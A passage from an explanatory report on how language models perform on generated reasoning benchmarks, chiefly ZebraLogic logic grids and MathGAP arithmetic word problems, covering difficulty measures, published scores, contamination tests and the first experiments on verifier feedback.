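The search space of a puzzle with N houses and M attributes is the number of grids that fit the setup before any clues are applied, which is (N!)^M. It is 216 for a 3×3 puzzle and (6!)⁶, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷, for a 6×6 one. Adding houses increases it much faster than adding attributes. A puzzle with 2 houses and 6 attributes has a search space of 64, while one with 6 houses and 2 attributes has a search space of 518,400, although both have 12 cells.

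The dataset has 40 puzzles for each of 25 sizes, from 2×2 to 6×6. Lin and colleagues sort the sizes into four groups:

- Small, with fewer than 10³ grids (320 puzzles)
- Medium, from 10³ up to 10⁶ (280 puzzles)
- Large, from 10⁶ up to 10¹⁰ (200 puzzles)
- X-Large, with 10¹⁰ or more (200 puzzles)

A large search space doesn't make a puzzle hard if the clues are direct. Suppose a 6×6 puzzle has five clues for each attribute, each of the form "the tea drinker lives in house 3". The solver copies down 30 values and puts the sixth value of each attribute in the only house left. Every clue is necessary, since removing one would leave two values that could swap places. The puzzle requires almost no reasoning, even though its search space is 1.4 × 10¹⁷. ZebraLogic's generator is unlikely to leave such a set of clues.

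The other measure, Z3 conflicts, is meant to capture how much trial and error a puzzle takes. Z3 fills in everything the clues force. When nothing more follows, it guesses a value and continues. If the guess leads to a contradiction, Z3 counts a conflict, records the combination that caused it so as not to repeat it, and backs up.

A small puzzle can produce a conflict. Suppose Ann, Bea and Cal live in three houses, one each. Ann lives next to Bea, Bea lives next to Cal, and Ann isn't in house 3. No clue places anyone directly. If the solver guesses that Bea is in house 1, Ann and Cal both have to be in house 2, which is a conflict. If it first guesses that Ann is in house 1, Bea has to be in house 2 and Cal in house 3, and there is no conflict. The number of conflicts depends on the order of the guesses, which is presumably why Lin and colleagues run Z3 on each puzzle 32 times and average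 the counts. A puzzle with zero conflicts usually needs only step-by-step deduction, like the 3×3 example.

Conflicts measure how hard a puzzle is for Z3, which doesn't make errors that a language model can make, such as misreading a clue or losing track of earlier deductions. A long puzzle with no conflicts can therefore still be hard for a language model.

### The original results

Each model saw one solved example and then had to give its reasoning and its grid in a fixed format. The table shows the share of puzzles solved.

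| Model | Overall | Small | Medium | Large | X-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 81.0% | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7% | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 32.6% | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.8% | 39.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

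o1 and R1 are reasoning models and the others are not. The comparison favors o1 a little, because Lin and colleagues ran it three times and kept the best result.

The overall score depends heavily on the mix of puzzle sizes. A model that solved every Small and Medium puzzle and nothing else would get 60%. Models with similar overall scores can therefore differ a lot on hard puzzles. R1, for example, is 2.3 points behind o1 overall but 14 points behind on the X-Large group.

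Scores for individual cells are harder to interpret. Llama-3.1-405B got 45.8% of cells right. Llama-3.1-8B got 13.7%, which is worse than random guessing, probably because many of its answers were incomplete or in the wrong format.

### More attempts or longer reasoning

Lin and colleagues also tested whether models do better with more computation per puzzle. One method, Best-of-N, samples N answers and picks one. GPT-4o wrote 128 answers per puzzle, and an oracle with access to the solution chose among them. GPT-4o's score rose from 31.7% to 69.1%, the share of puzzles for which at least one of the 128 answers was right.

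The gain was small on the hardest puzzles, where the score rose from 0.5% to 7.0%. If GPT-4o had the same 0.5% chance on each of these puzzles, 128 independent attempts would solve about 47% of them (1 − 0.995¹²⁸). The same calculation gives 96% for the Large group, but the actual score was 49.0%. Each single-attempt rate is a rough estimate from 200 puzzles, but the gap is big enough to suggest that GPT-4o had some chance on a minority of the puzzles and almost none on the rest, where extra attempts help little.

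Without an oracle, most of the gain disappeared. Majority voting, which chooses the answer whose cells agree most with the other answers, reached 38.0% with 32 samples and 37.6% with 128. A reward model, a separate model trained to rate answers, reached 33.9%. Voting worked for a million moves of Tower of Hanoi because the right move was nearly always the most common answer, but it rarely picks the right grid when a model solves a puzzle once in 40 attempts.

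An oracle is more realistic here than for most tasks, though. A program that can read the clues can check the grids one by one, and the first that fits is the solution because only one does.

Reasoning models instead use the extra computation for one long answer. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview wrote over 5,000 hidden reasoning tokens per puzzle on average, about ten times as many as GPT-4o wrote in total. On puzzles with fewer than 20 Z3 conflicts, o1-preview wrote roughly 400 hidden tokens per conflict. Above 30 conflicts, its reasoning stopped getting longer. Asking GPT-4o to check its own answer hardly helped.

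### The "curse of complexity"

Lin and colleagues call the decline in accuracy on larger puzzles the "curse of complexity". Most of the models they tested struggled once a puzzle had more than about 10⁷ possible grids or 20 Z3 conflicts. Larger models did better mainly on easier puzzles. From Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.1-405B, the score doubled on Small puzzles but stayed at zero on X-Large ones. In the published version, they write that the decline persists with larger models and more computation, and that this suggests "fundamental constraints in current LLM reasoning capabilities".

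Accuracy still falls with puzzle size in newer models, but it now collapses at much larger sizes. At its medium reasoning setting, o3-mini solved 88% of the Large group (cited by Bruun and Smart), compared with 2.5% for GPT-4o. At its high setting, it solved 91.7% of all puzzles and still led the ZebraLogic leaderboard in June 2026, according to *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026). It must therefore have solved at least 117 of the 200 X-Large puzzles (58.5%), even if it solved all 800 in the three easier groups. o1 solved 42.5% of the X-Large puzzles.

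The top model in mid-2026 dates from early 2025, probably because few people still submit results, so its score of 91.7% is a poor guide to what the best current models can do. It also left only 83 of the 1,000 puzzles unsolved, so the benchmark can measure little further improvement. Skaisgiris and colleagues therefore built ZebraExtreme, a set of 400 puzzles from 7×5 up to 8×10, with search spaces of up to about 10⁴⁶.

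Their results for small models also weaken the case for a fundamental limit. They tested Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, which is about a hundredth of the size of Llama-3.1-405B. These are its scores without any tools:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Overall | Small | Medium | Large | X-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 52.7% | 98.4% | 71.1% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Instruct | 66.1% | 97.8% | 85.7% | 48.0% | 6.0% |
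| Thinking | 27.5% | 79.1% | 7.9% | 0% | 0% |

The instruct version solved twice as many puzzles as Llama-3.1-405B. Training clearly matters more than size here. The thinking version did worst, but each answer was capped at 4,096 tokens, fewer than the o1 models used on average for their hidden reasoning alone. It probably ran out of tokens before finishing, so its score reflects the limit more than its ability to reason.

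The decline is less mysterious than the size of the search space can make it look. Going from 5×5 to 6×6 multiplies the number of possible grids by over five million, but a model that reasons by deduction doesn't check them one by one. It has 36 cells to fill instead of 25, more clues to track, and more chances to make a mistake.

Skaisgiris and colleagues also separated reading the clues from deduction. In their system, the model only translates each clue into a formal constraint, and an ordinary solver finds the grid. Before any feedback from the solver, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 52.7% to 82.6% overall and from 0% to 47.5% on the X-Large group. Scores with the solver reached as high as 97.9%. Most of the small model's failures without the solver therefore came from deduction. But it also misread at least one clue in about half of the X-Large puzzles, since the solver would have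 found the solution if every clue had been translated correctly.

### Does NP-completeness make long reasoning unavoidable?

Lin and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a limit. They argue that because solving these puzzles is NP-complete, the number of reasoning tokens a fixed-size model needs may grow exponentially with puzzle size. Solving the puzzles is NP-complete, but their conclusion doesn't follow from that.

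NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. Solving logic-grid puzzles is NP-complete because they can express the NP-complete problem of completing a Latin square, a grid in which each symbol appears once in every row and every column. Each row becomes an attribute and each column becomes a house. Clues of the form "X lives in house 3" give the cells already filled in, and clues of the form "X and Y don't live in the same house" stop a symbol from appearing twice in a column.

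It isn't known whether NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time (the P versus NP question). If they can, the chains of reasoning needed to solve the puzzles don't have to grow exponentially. If they can't, the chains must grow faster than any polynomial on the hardest puzzles. This is because a language model does a limited amount of computation per token, so a short chain that always solved the puzzle would itself be a polynomial-time method. Even then, the growth might not be exponential. For example, 2^√n grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ.

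For exponential growth, researchers used to rely on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It holds that every method for solving 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain form can be true, takes at least 2^(cn) steps on the worst formulas, where n is the number of variables and c is some constant above zero. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI disproved the hypothesis in October 2026. OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly 2^(n · log log n / √(log n)) steps, up to constant factors in the exponent, and that exponent grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model at Anthropic found another such algorithm, described in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The hypothesis can therefore no longer support the inference.

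However, the refutation doesn't make logic-grid puzzles easier. Fortnow points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for many other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Logic grids seem to have the same problem. A direct translation needs one true-or-false variable for each combination of value and house, or 216 for a 6×6 puzzle. The puzzle has about 2⁵⁷ possible grids, so trying them all takes far fewer than 2²¹⁶ steps. As the number of houses grows, the saving from the new algorithm is too small to make up for the extra variables.

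The algorithm doesn't help in practice either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Stefan Szeider of TU Wien calculates that the version with the best bound is still an exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every formula that fits in a computer's memory. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the algorithm will never beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method Z3 uses and the source of ZebraLogic's conflict counts.

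NP-completeness is also a weak guide to this benchmark because it describes how the worst cases behave as puzzles grow without limit, while ZebraLogic's puzzles are drawn at random and have at most 36 cells. Many of them need little or no trial and error. The number of conflicts in these puzzles is better evidence of how much reasoning they take.

### Famous puzzles in disguise

Contamination is a particular risk with well-known logic puzzles. Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, tested for it with Mystery-Zebra, a benchmark that includes two famous 5×5 puzzles, "Zebra" and "Einstein", whose solutions appear on many websites.

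Beyer and Reed turned each clue into a formula. "The dog owner drinks coffee", for example, became A = B. They then put the formulas back into words, replacing either one or more whole categories, such as drinks with hobbies, or only the items within categories, such as yellow with azure. The steps to the solution stayed the same in every version.

GPT-4o filled in almost every cell of the original Einstein puzzle correctly. Its accuracy fell as more categories changed, to close to 20%, the score for random guessing, when all five were replaced. DeepSeek-R1 did well with up to two new categories and then got worse too, although it stayed well above chance when only the items changed. On the Zebra puzzle, most models did better on a version with simpler, more uniform wording than on the one found online, so wording also affects accuracy.

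This is good evidence that GPT-4o was recalling the Einstein puzzle, particularly since it solved only one of the 200 X-Large ZebraLogic puzzles, a group that includes the 5×5 size. But the test for recall uses only two puzzles and three versions of each kind of change, so it doesn't allow precise estimates.

The other part of Mystery-Zebra has 4,250 new puzzles at 12 levels of difficulty, based on how much information the clues give. Easy clues link two items directly. Harder ones place someone somewhere to the right of someone else, or state that one of two things is true. Llama 3.3-70B got 57% of cells right at level 1 and 31% at level 12. Some of that drop may come from grid size, because certain clues need at least three houses, so some levels lack the smallest grids. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters beat the 72-billion version at every level, although the scores count only answers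 in the right format.

### Clues that don't matter

In a ZebraLogic puzzle every clue is necessary, so a model never has to decide whether a clue matters. Bruun and Smart added red herrings, clues that don't help solve the puzzle. One is that the person who plays handball knows that snails are molluscs. Another is that the person with glasses doesn't live in house 1, although glasses aren't part of the puzzle.

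o3-mini was tested on 100 puzzles of each size, with and without red herrings. One red herring lowered the share of puzzles it solved by about 1 percentage point on average, and five lowered it by about 3. The effect was concentrated in larger puzzles. On 4×5 puzzles, five red herrings lowered the share by 15 points, with a standard error of 7. For GPT-4o mini, which isn't a reasoning model, the average drop was about 2 points, but it already failed most of the larger puzzles without red herrings.

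With five red herrings, o3-mini solved 42% of the 4×5 puzzles, compared with 88% of ZebraLogic's Large group. Bruun and Smart's figures don't support their claim that red herrings can fully explain the difference. Adding back the estimated 15-point effect of the red herrings gives 57%, and an effect two standard errors larger would give only 71%. Part of the remaining gap may come from their generator, which has 14 types of clue, including some that ZebraLogic lacks, such as "not between". The 88% is also an average over five sizes. Two sets of logic-grid puzzles with the same number of houses and attributes can differ a lot in difficulty.

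The puzzles' subject and language made little difference. o3-mini solved 40% of the house puzzles in English and 33% in Danish, and 42% of a Danish set about open sandwiches. With 100 puzzles in each set, these gaps are too small to be meaningful.

### Where the reasoning goes wrong

Lin and colleagues read o1's visible explanations and found that it sometimes ruled out three of five houses for a person, then correctly picked one of the remaining two without saying why. A wrong grid doesn't show which step failed.

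*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool to find the faulty steps. A language model labels each step in a chain of reasoning as, for example, deriving a fact, making an assumption, checking a result or rejecting an option. An ordinary program then uses the labels to build a tree, in which each assumption opens a new branch and each branch records the cells filled in so far. Because the puzzle has one known solution, the program can check at every point whether the branch can still reach it.

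In one example, Qwen3-8B splits a ZebraLogic puzzle into two cases at step 66. At step 86 it abandons case 2, although that case can still lead to the solution. Steps 87 and 88 reword something it had already worked out at step 68. At step 90 it derives a fact that contradicts the assumption of case 1, and at step 112 it correctly rejects that case. A process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps, missed the error at step 90 and flagged the correct rejection at step 112 as an error.

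Four annotators checked samples of the flagged steps. They agreed with 78% of ARBOR's flags for unsupported deductions, compared with 9% of the process reward model's. Steps flagged for giving up too early on a good branch were harder to judge, and the annotators agreed with only 32% of those flags.

Li and colleagues pooled ZebraLogic with two other tasks, an arithmetic game and a planning test, and compared reasoning chains of the same length on the same task. Chains with a deduction that contradicted earlier steps had about 2.9 times the odds of ending in a wrong answer as chains without one. Deriving the same fact again made almost no difference to the odds. When a model abandoned a good branch, it usually still reached the solution, but it typically used about a fifth of its tokens elsewhere before returning to that branch.

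On ZebraLogic, Qwen3-8B mostly failed by reaching the limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt. Its reasoning chains were long and often repeated facts it had already derived in another case. The usual score counts these unfinished attempts as failures, just like grids with a wrong deduction.

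## What does MathGAP measure?

MathGAP generates arithmetic word problems to test whether a language model can combine many simple facts correctly. Each step is an easy addition or subtraction. The tester chooses how many steps a problem needs and how they depend on one another. In the original experiments, accuracy fell as the problems grew, and fell most on problems whose solutions branch.

Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues (2024) designed *MathGAP* to avoid the contamination and fixed difficulty of existing tests such as GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems.

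### From sentences to logical forms

MathGAP represents the meaning of each sentence as one of five kinds of logical form, which are formal statements with slots for the people, the objects and the number.

| Logical form | Example of a sentence |
|---|---|
| Container | Isabella has 8 apples |
| Comparison | Lucy has 4 more apples than Isabella |
| Transfer | Isabella receives 3 apples from Lucy |
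| Part-whole | Isabella and Lucy combine their apples |
| Comparison of differences | Sam has as many more apples than Lucy as Emily has more than John |

For example, the first sentence becomes something like container(Isabella, 8, apples). Other wordings can have the same logical form, as "Isabella owns 8 apples" does.

Inference rules state what follows from a combination of logical forms. In the table, x and y are numbers.

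| Known facts | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| A has x, and B has y more than A | B has x + y |
| A has x, and A receives y from B | A now has x + y |
| A has x, and B has y | B has y − x more than A |
| A has x, D has y more than C, and B has as many more than A as D has more than C | B has x + y |
| Several people have x₁, x₂, and so on | Together they have x₁ + x₂ + … |

The comparison rule also works in the other direction. If Alexander has 20 litres of milk, which is 16 more than Matthew has, then Matthew has 4. A model that adds because the problem contains the word "more" gets this wrong.

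### A worked example

The problem below has the same five people, the same answer (19) and a solution of the same size as the paper's example, but its amounts and wording are made up.

- Isabella has 8 apples.
- Lucy has 4 more apples than Isabella.
- John has 3 apples.
- Emily has 10 apples.
- Sam has as many more apples than Lucy as Emily has more than John.
- How many apples does Sam have?

A proof tree shows how the facts lead to the answer. The facts in the text are its leaves, each inference combines the facts on the branches below it, and the answer is the root. Here the root is at the top:

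```
Sam has 19
├── Lucy has 12
│   ├── Isabella has 8
│   └── Lucy has 4 more than Isabella
├── Emily has 7 more than John
│   ├── John has 3
│   └── Emily has 10
└── Sam has as many more than Lucy as Emily has more than John
```

MathGAP writes out the solution by going through the tree in post-order, handling everything below a conclusion before the conclusion itself. Isabella has 8 apples and Lucy has 4 more, so Lucy has 8 + 4 = 12. John has 3 and Emily has 10, so Emily has 10 − 3 = 7 more than John. Sam therefore has 7 more than Lucy, or 12 + 7 = 19.

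Adding up every number in the text gives 25, so a model can't solve this problem without working out who has what.

### Depth, width, shape and order

The depth of a proof tree is the number of inference steps on the longest path from a leaf to the root. The tree's width is the number of leaves, which is also the number of facts in the text. The example has depth 2 and width 5.

A tree is linear if each step uses at most one conclusion from an earlier step, so the solver can keep a single running result. A tree is nonlinear if some step combines two or more earlier conclusions. The example is nonlinear because the last step needs both Lucy's 12 and the difference of 7.

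*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026), a later study that used MathGAP problems, gives a linear example of depth 5. Alexander has 20 litres of milk, which is 16 more than Matthew. Olivia has 19 more than Matthew, and Ava has 12 fewer than Olivia. Ava then receives 10 litres from Abigail, and Emma has 4 more than Ava. Each step starts from the previous result, giving 20, 4, 23, 11, 21 and finally 25 litres, which is how much Emma has.

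Part-whole problems have wide, shallow trees. In one example, Emma, Ava, Abigail, Olivia and Matthew have 2, 5, 7, 4 and 6 vases, and the solver must find the total, 24. The tree has five leaves and one inference. Adding more people adds leaves, but the depth stays at 1. Mordig and colleagues point out that a solver can ignore the people and add every number in the text. They also left out part-whole problems with only one person, because models often responded as if these were trick questions.

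Depth and width describe the shortest proof, which may not be how a model solves the problem. A model that adds eleven amounts one at a time performs ten additions, each using the previous total, which is as many operations as in a linear problem of depth 10. The part-whole problem is shallow for the model only if it can add all eleven numbers in one step.

The tester can also reorder the sentences without changing the tree. By default, the text presents the facts in the order the solution uses them. Moving a comparison to the front leaves the facts and the answer the same, but the solver has to set that fact aside until it becomes useful. Moving a transfer could change what the problem means, because a sentence like "Ava then receives 10 litres" refers to a moment in a sequence.

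### The generator

The generator builds a problem backwards from its answer:

1. It starts at the root with a logical form such as "Sam has 19 apples".
2. It picks an inference rule that could produce this conclusion and chooses the facts the rule needs. For 19, these could be "Lucy has 12", "Emily has 7 more than John", and the comparison of differences that links them.
3. It treats some of those facts as new conclusions and repeats the process below them, until the tree has the depth, width and shape that the tester asked for.
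4. It turns the leaves into sentences with templates, and the root into a question.
5. It reads the worked solution off the tree in post-order.

Each rule in MathGAP determines its conclusion exactly, so the generator doesn't need a solver to check that the answer is unique, whereas ZebraLogic's generator does. The verifier only compares the model's final number with the number at the root of the proof tree. It doesn't check the steps, although the generator has a correct version of each one.

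A tester can also put problems with worked solutions in the prompt as examples for the model to learn from, and choose how complex those examples are. MathGAP can therefore test a model's ability to generalise from easy problems to harder ones, as well as its arithmetic.

### The original experiments

Opedal and colleagues ran four experiments. Each test set had 400 problems, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 points.

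| Experiment | What changes | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Linear depth | The number of steps in a chain | 6 to 10 |
| Width | The number of amounts to add up | 7 to 11 |
| Nonlinear depth | The number of levels in a branching tree | 3 to 6 |
| Sentence order | Which sentence moves to the front | One sentence per problem |

A chain with 6 to 10 steps contains 7 to 11 facts, so the linear problems and the width problems are about equally long.

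The main experiments used five models: Mixtral-8x7B, the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. None of them is a reasoning model. Each saw the test problems with four kinds of prompt:

- no examples
- solved examples of the simplest problems
- a range of solved examples, all simpler than the test problems
- solved examples as complex as the test problems

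Accuracy fell for most models as the linear problems got deeper and as the sums got wider. It fell more sharply on nonlinear problems, which were hard even for the strongest models tested. Moving one sentence to the front of a problem also affected accuracy, although the arithmetic was identical.

The models still solved some of the complex problems, and Opedal and colleagues concluded that generalisation to harder problems is noisy. A model that had only memorised common kinds of word problem should fail on nearly all the larger ones, while one that had fully mastered the rules should solve nearly all of them.

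### Why branching makes a problem harder

Nonlinear problems get long quickly as they get deeper, though the exact length depends on which rules the generator picks. In the example above, Sam's amount depends on Lucy's amount and the difference between Emily's and John's. In a deeper problem, each of these three amounts has its own branch. The table compares a chain with a tree that repeats this pattern wherever it fits.

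| Depth | Facts in a chain | Steps in a chain | Facts in the branching tree | Steps in the branching tree | Results to set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 21 | 15 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 42 | 31 | 4 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 85 | 63 | 5 |

The branching tree has 2ᵈ − 1 steps at depth d, the same formula that gives the number of moves in Tower of Hanoi. This exponential growth is one reason to test nonlinear problems only up to depth 6, where the linear tests begin.

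Length is only part of the explanation, though. A branching tree of depth 3 and a chain of depth 9 both have ten facts, and the branching tree takes fewer steps (7 instead of 9). But as the last column shows, the branching tree requires the solver to set a finished result aside, work out something unrelated, and then return to the right earlier result, while a chain requires only the latest result and the next sentence. A depth-3 tree of this kind has up to two results waiting at once.

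A language model's earlier results remain in the text it has written, but it has to find the right one among many similar sentences about people and apples. The comparison of differences makes this harder because a single sentence mentions four people, and swapping two of them changes the answer.

The same explanation would account for the effect of sentence order. When a fact from the middle of a chain moves to the front, the next sentence no longer continues from the previous one. The solver has to notice that the fact isn't useful yet and look back for it later. Opedal and colleagues measured only final-answer accuracy, so their experiments can't confirm that this is where the models went wrong.

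### Why examples in the prompt didn't reliably help

Opedal and colleagues found that models didn't always do best when the prompt showed them solved problems just like the test problems. Prompts with no examples, or with a varied range of simpler ones, sometimes gave similar or better accuracy.

One possible reason is that the examples teach something the models already know. All five can solve short word problems step by step, and another solved example doesn't make the seventh step of a new problem more reliable. Similarly, the Apple researchers found that supplying the Tower of Hanoi algorithm didn't help models, which could probably already state it.

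Complex examples are also long. At the depths in the table above, a few solved nonlinear problems would put hundreds of sentences with similar names and numbers before the actual question, and the model could mistake any of them for part of it. Simple examples show the format and method in a few lines. This difference in length would explain why a range of simpler problems sometimes worked as well as complex ones, but the experiments don't separate the effects of length and content.

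The evidence for easy-to-hard generalisation is therefore mixed. Models sometimes did as well with simpler examples as with examples as hard as the test problems, which looks like successful generalisation. But they sometimes did as well with no examples, in which case they may have learned nothing from the prompt.

### Reasoning models from 2024 and early 2025

Opedal and colleagues later tested two reasoning models on their hardest set of problems. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 5% and DeepSeek-R1 solved 11%. As with Tower of Hanoi, the token limit can also affect the scores of models that write long chains of thought, so these results are hard to interpret as a limit on reasoning.

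The scores are also old, since OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The scores show that the generator could then produce problems that the first reasoning models almost always failed, but they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Later models

Mordig and colleagues measured how accuracy changes with depth in much smaller models, before any extra training. They used 128 problems per size and allowed up to 2,000 tokens per answer, a limit the models generally didn't reach. Their results on linear problems can show whether a constant error rate per step explains the decline. If it does, accuracy at depth 10 should be the square of accuracy at depth 5, since the solver has to get through five steps twice.

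| Model | Depth 5, measured | Depth 10, expected at a constant error rate | Depth 10, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39% | 15% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75% | 56% | 62% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 66% | 44% | 33% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 98% | 96% | 83% |

A constant error rate per step roughly fits the results for Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 0.6B's departure from it could be chance. The other two models did clearly worse at depth 10 than a constant rate predicts. Qwen3 1.7B made almost no errors up to depth 5 and then declined faster, much like the larger models on Tower of Hanoi. So even when every step is equally easy, some models make more errors per step in longer problems.

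The width problems gave a different ranking. The next table compares linear problems of depth 10 with part-whole problems of width 11. Each problem has eleven facts and takes ten operations if the model adds one number at a time.

| Model | Chain of ten steps | Sum of eleven amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62% | 15% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 33% | 70% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 83% | 88% |

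Llama 3.2 3B did four times as well on the chain as on the sum, while Qwen3 0.6B did twice as well on the sum. One possible reason is that a chain forces the model to write down each intermediate result, whereas on a sum it can write all eleven numbers on one line and guess the total. A model that adds in small steps avoids that problem. Depth and width are separate sources of difficulty, and a single MathGAP score averaged over both would hide this.

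Larger models have also had trouble with some sets of MathGAP problems. At its high reasoning setting and with no learning, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model with about 70 times as many parameters as Qwen3 1.7B, solved 47.2% of the problems that Nasvytis and colleagues used. Chandra and colleagues, who drew on a pool of 280 problems, measured 51.0%.

Nasvytis and colleagues chose tasks on which gpt-oss-120b still had room to improve, so its low starting score is partly a result of that selection. The scores don't show that gpt-oss-120b is worse at arithmetic than a much smaller model that solves 83% of ten-step chains. A MathGAP score is hard to interpret without knowing the depth, width and shape of the problems.

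A model's MathGAP score can rise without any change to its weights. Chandra and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b from 51.0% to 86.3% by adding short written lessons from its earlier attempts to the prompt. The model must already have been able to do the arithmetic in most of the problems it had failed. The strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of gpt-oss-120b, so neither figure is a good estimate of what they would score.

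### What the problems leave out

MathGAP's control over its problems limits their variety. Templates produce the sentences, so the text lacks the ambiguity and varied style of problems that people write. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues name this as a limitation of the synthetic problems they used. The five logical forms also cover only addition and subtraction of amounts that people own, which leaves out rates, percentages, geometry and any problem in which the solver has to decide what to calculate.

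Checking only the final number is least reliable for part-whole problems, where adding every number always gives the right answer. In nonlinear problems, a model is much less likely to reach the right number by a wrong method, though two errors can still cancel out.

### Comparison with iGSM and GSM-Symbolic

Researchers also built two other generated sets of word problems in response to doubts about GSM8K. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple released GSM-Symbolic in 2024, which turns GSM8K questions into templates and fills them with new names and numbers. A model that can solve a problem about Sophie's 31 blocks should also solve the same problem about Emma's 47 blocks, but the models' scores varied from one filling to the next and dropped when only the numbers changed. Some versions add or remove a clause to change the difficulty.

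iGSM, which Tian Ye and colleagues introduced in 2024, generates a new network of quantities for every problem, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom and of pens in each backpack. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which uses about 3,300 of these problems as a test, describes the difficulty as growing with the size of the reasoning graph. Many of the objects and relations in the text are redundant, so the solver has to work out which quantities the question depends on. Ye and colleagues built the set mainly to train small models from scratch and study how they reason. They kept the numbers small by doing all the arithmetic modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23.

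| Set | What the generator varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | Names and numbers, and in some versions the number of clauses | The structure of an existing GSM8K question |
| iGSM | The network of quantities and its size, including quantities that don't matter | The kinds of object and relation, and arithmetic modulo 23 |
| MathGAP | The depth, width and shape of the proof, and the order of the sentences | The five logical forms and the rules for combining them |

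MathGAP lets a tester keep a problem's surface simple and change one property of its proof at a time. For example, a tester can give a model ten facts in a chain and ten facts in a branching tree, and attribute the difference in scores to the proof's shape. GSM-Symbolic mainly tests whether a model can still solve a familiar problem when its surface details change. In iGSM, making a problem larger usually changes several proof properties at once.

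*Structural Chain-of-Thought* keeps each GSM8K problem and the order of its calculations but gives the four arithmetic operators new meanings. In one problem "+" might mean twice the first number plus the second, so a memorised answer is useless.

MathGAP's original problems have no irrelevant facts, since every leaf of the tree contributes to the answer. The same is true of the clues in ZebraLogic. One version of GSM-Symbolic adds a sentence that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer, and some models lost up to 65% of their accuracy on it. In *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?*, Opedal, Zengaffinen and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant information to problems with known proofs. Accuracy fell markedly, even when the additions were few and on the same subject as the rest of the problem. The models also often worked out amounts that the question didn't need.

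## Does feedback help a model fix the puzzle it just failed?

Feedback that contains part of the answer clearly helps a model fix a failed puzzle. When a verifier reports only that something is wrong, most of the improvement seems to come from trying again. A failed attempt that stays in the prompt can make the next attempt worse.

### What a verifier can report

Suppose a model has to move three disks from peg 0 to peg 2. Its first three moves are correct and leave disk 3 on peg 0 and disks 1 and 2 on peg 1. Its fourth move puts disk 3 on top of disk 1, which is illegal. The table lists the feedback the model could get, roughly from least to most informative.

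| Kind of feedback | Example for this attempt |
|---|---|
| Verdict | The answer is wrong. |
| Location of the error | Move 4 is illegal because disk 3 lands on disk 1. |
| Written critique | You sent the largest disk to the peg where you had stacked the others. Keep track of which peg is empty. |
| Length of the best solution | From the position before move 4, the shortest solution takes 4 moves. |
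| Correction | Move 4 should take disk 3 to peg 2. |

A simulator that checks each move can produce the verdict and the location of the error. A critique has to come from a person or another language model, either of which can be wrong. Giving the length or the correction requires a program that solves the puzzle.

These messages rule out different numbers of answers to a logic grid. In the 3×3 example with Eric, Peter and Arnold, there are 216 possible grids. The verdict "wrong" rules out one of them, the message that Arnold isn't in house 1 rules out 72, and the message that Peter is in house 1 rules out 144. The clues already imply all of this, so the feedback only saves the model some deduction.

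### Repair, learning and extra attempts

A model that corrects its fourth move after feedback may make the same mistake on a new puzzle, because nothing carries over from the first conversation unless someone trains the model on the result or stores a lesson in its prompt. Testers measure repair by counting the failed instances the model solves after feedback, and learning by its accuracy on held-out instances without feedback. The experiments with models below measure only repair.

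A test of repair also needs a control for extra attempts. A model that solves a puzzle 20% of the time has a 59% chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts. If its score rises from 20% to 59% after three rounds of feedback, the feedback may have contributed nothing. To measure the effect of feedback, the tester has to compare this score with the score from the same number of attempts without feedback.

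### Asking GPT-4o to check itself

In *ZebraLogic*, Lin and colleagues tested the least informative kinds of feedback. In one version, they replied to the model's answer by saying it might be wrong and asking the model to find and correct any mistakes. In another, they told the model whether its answer was right, then asked it to re-examine the clues after a wrong answer or repeat a right one.

| Share of puzzles solved | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
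|---|---|---|
| First answer | 31.7% | 20.1% |
| After one self-check | 33.0% | 21.1% |
| After a second self-check | 32.1% | not tested |
| After hearing the verdict | 34.8% | 22.3% |

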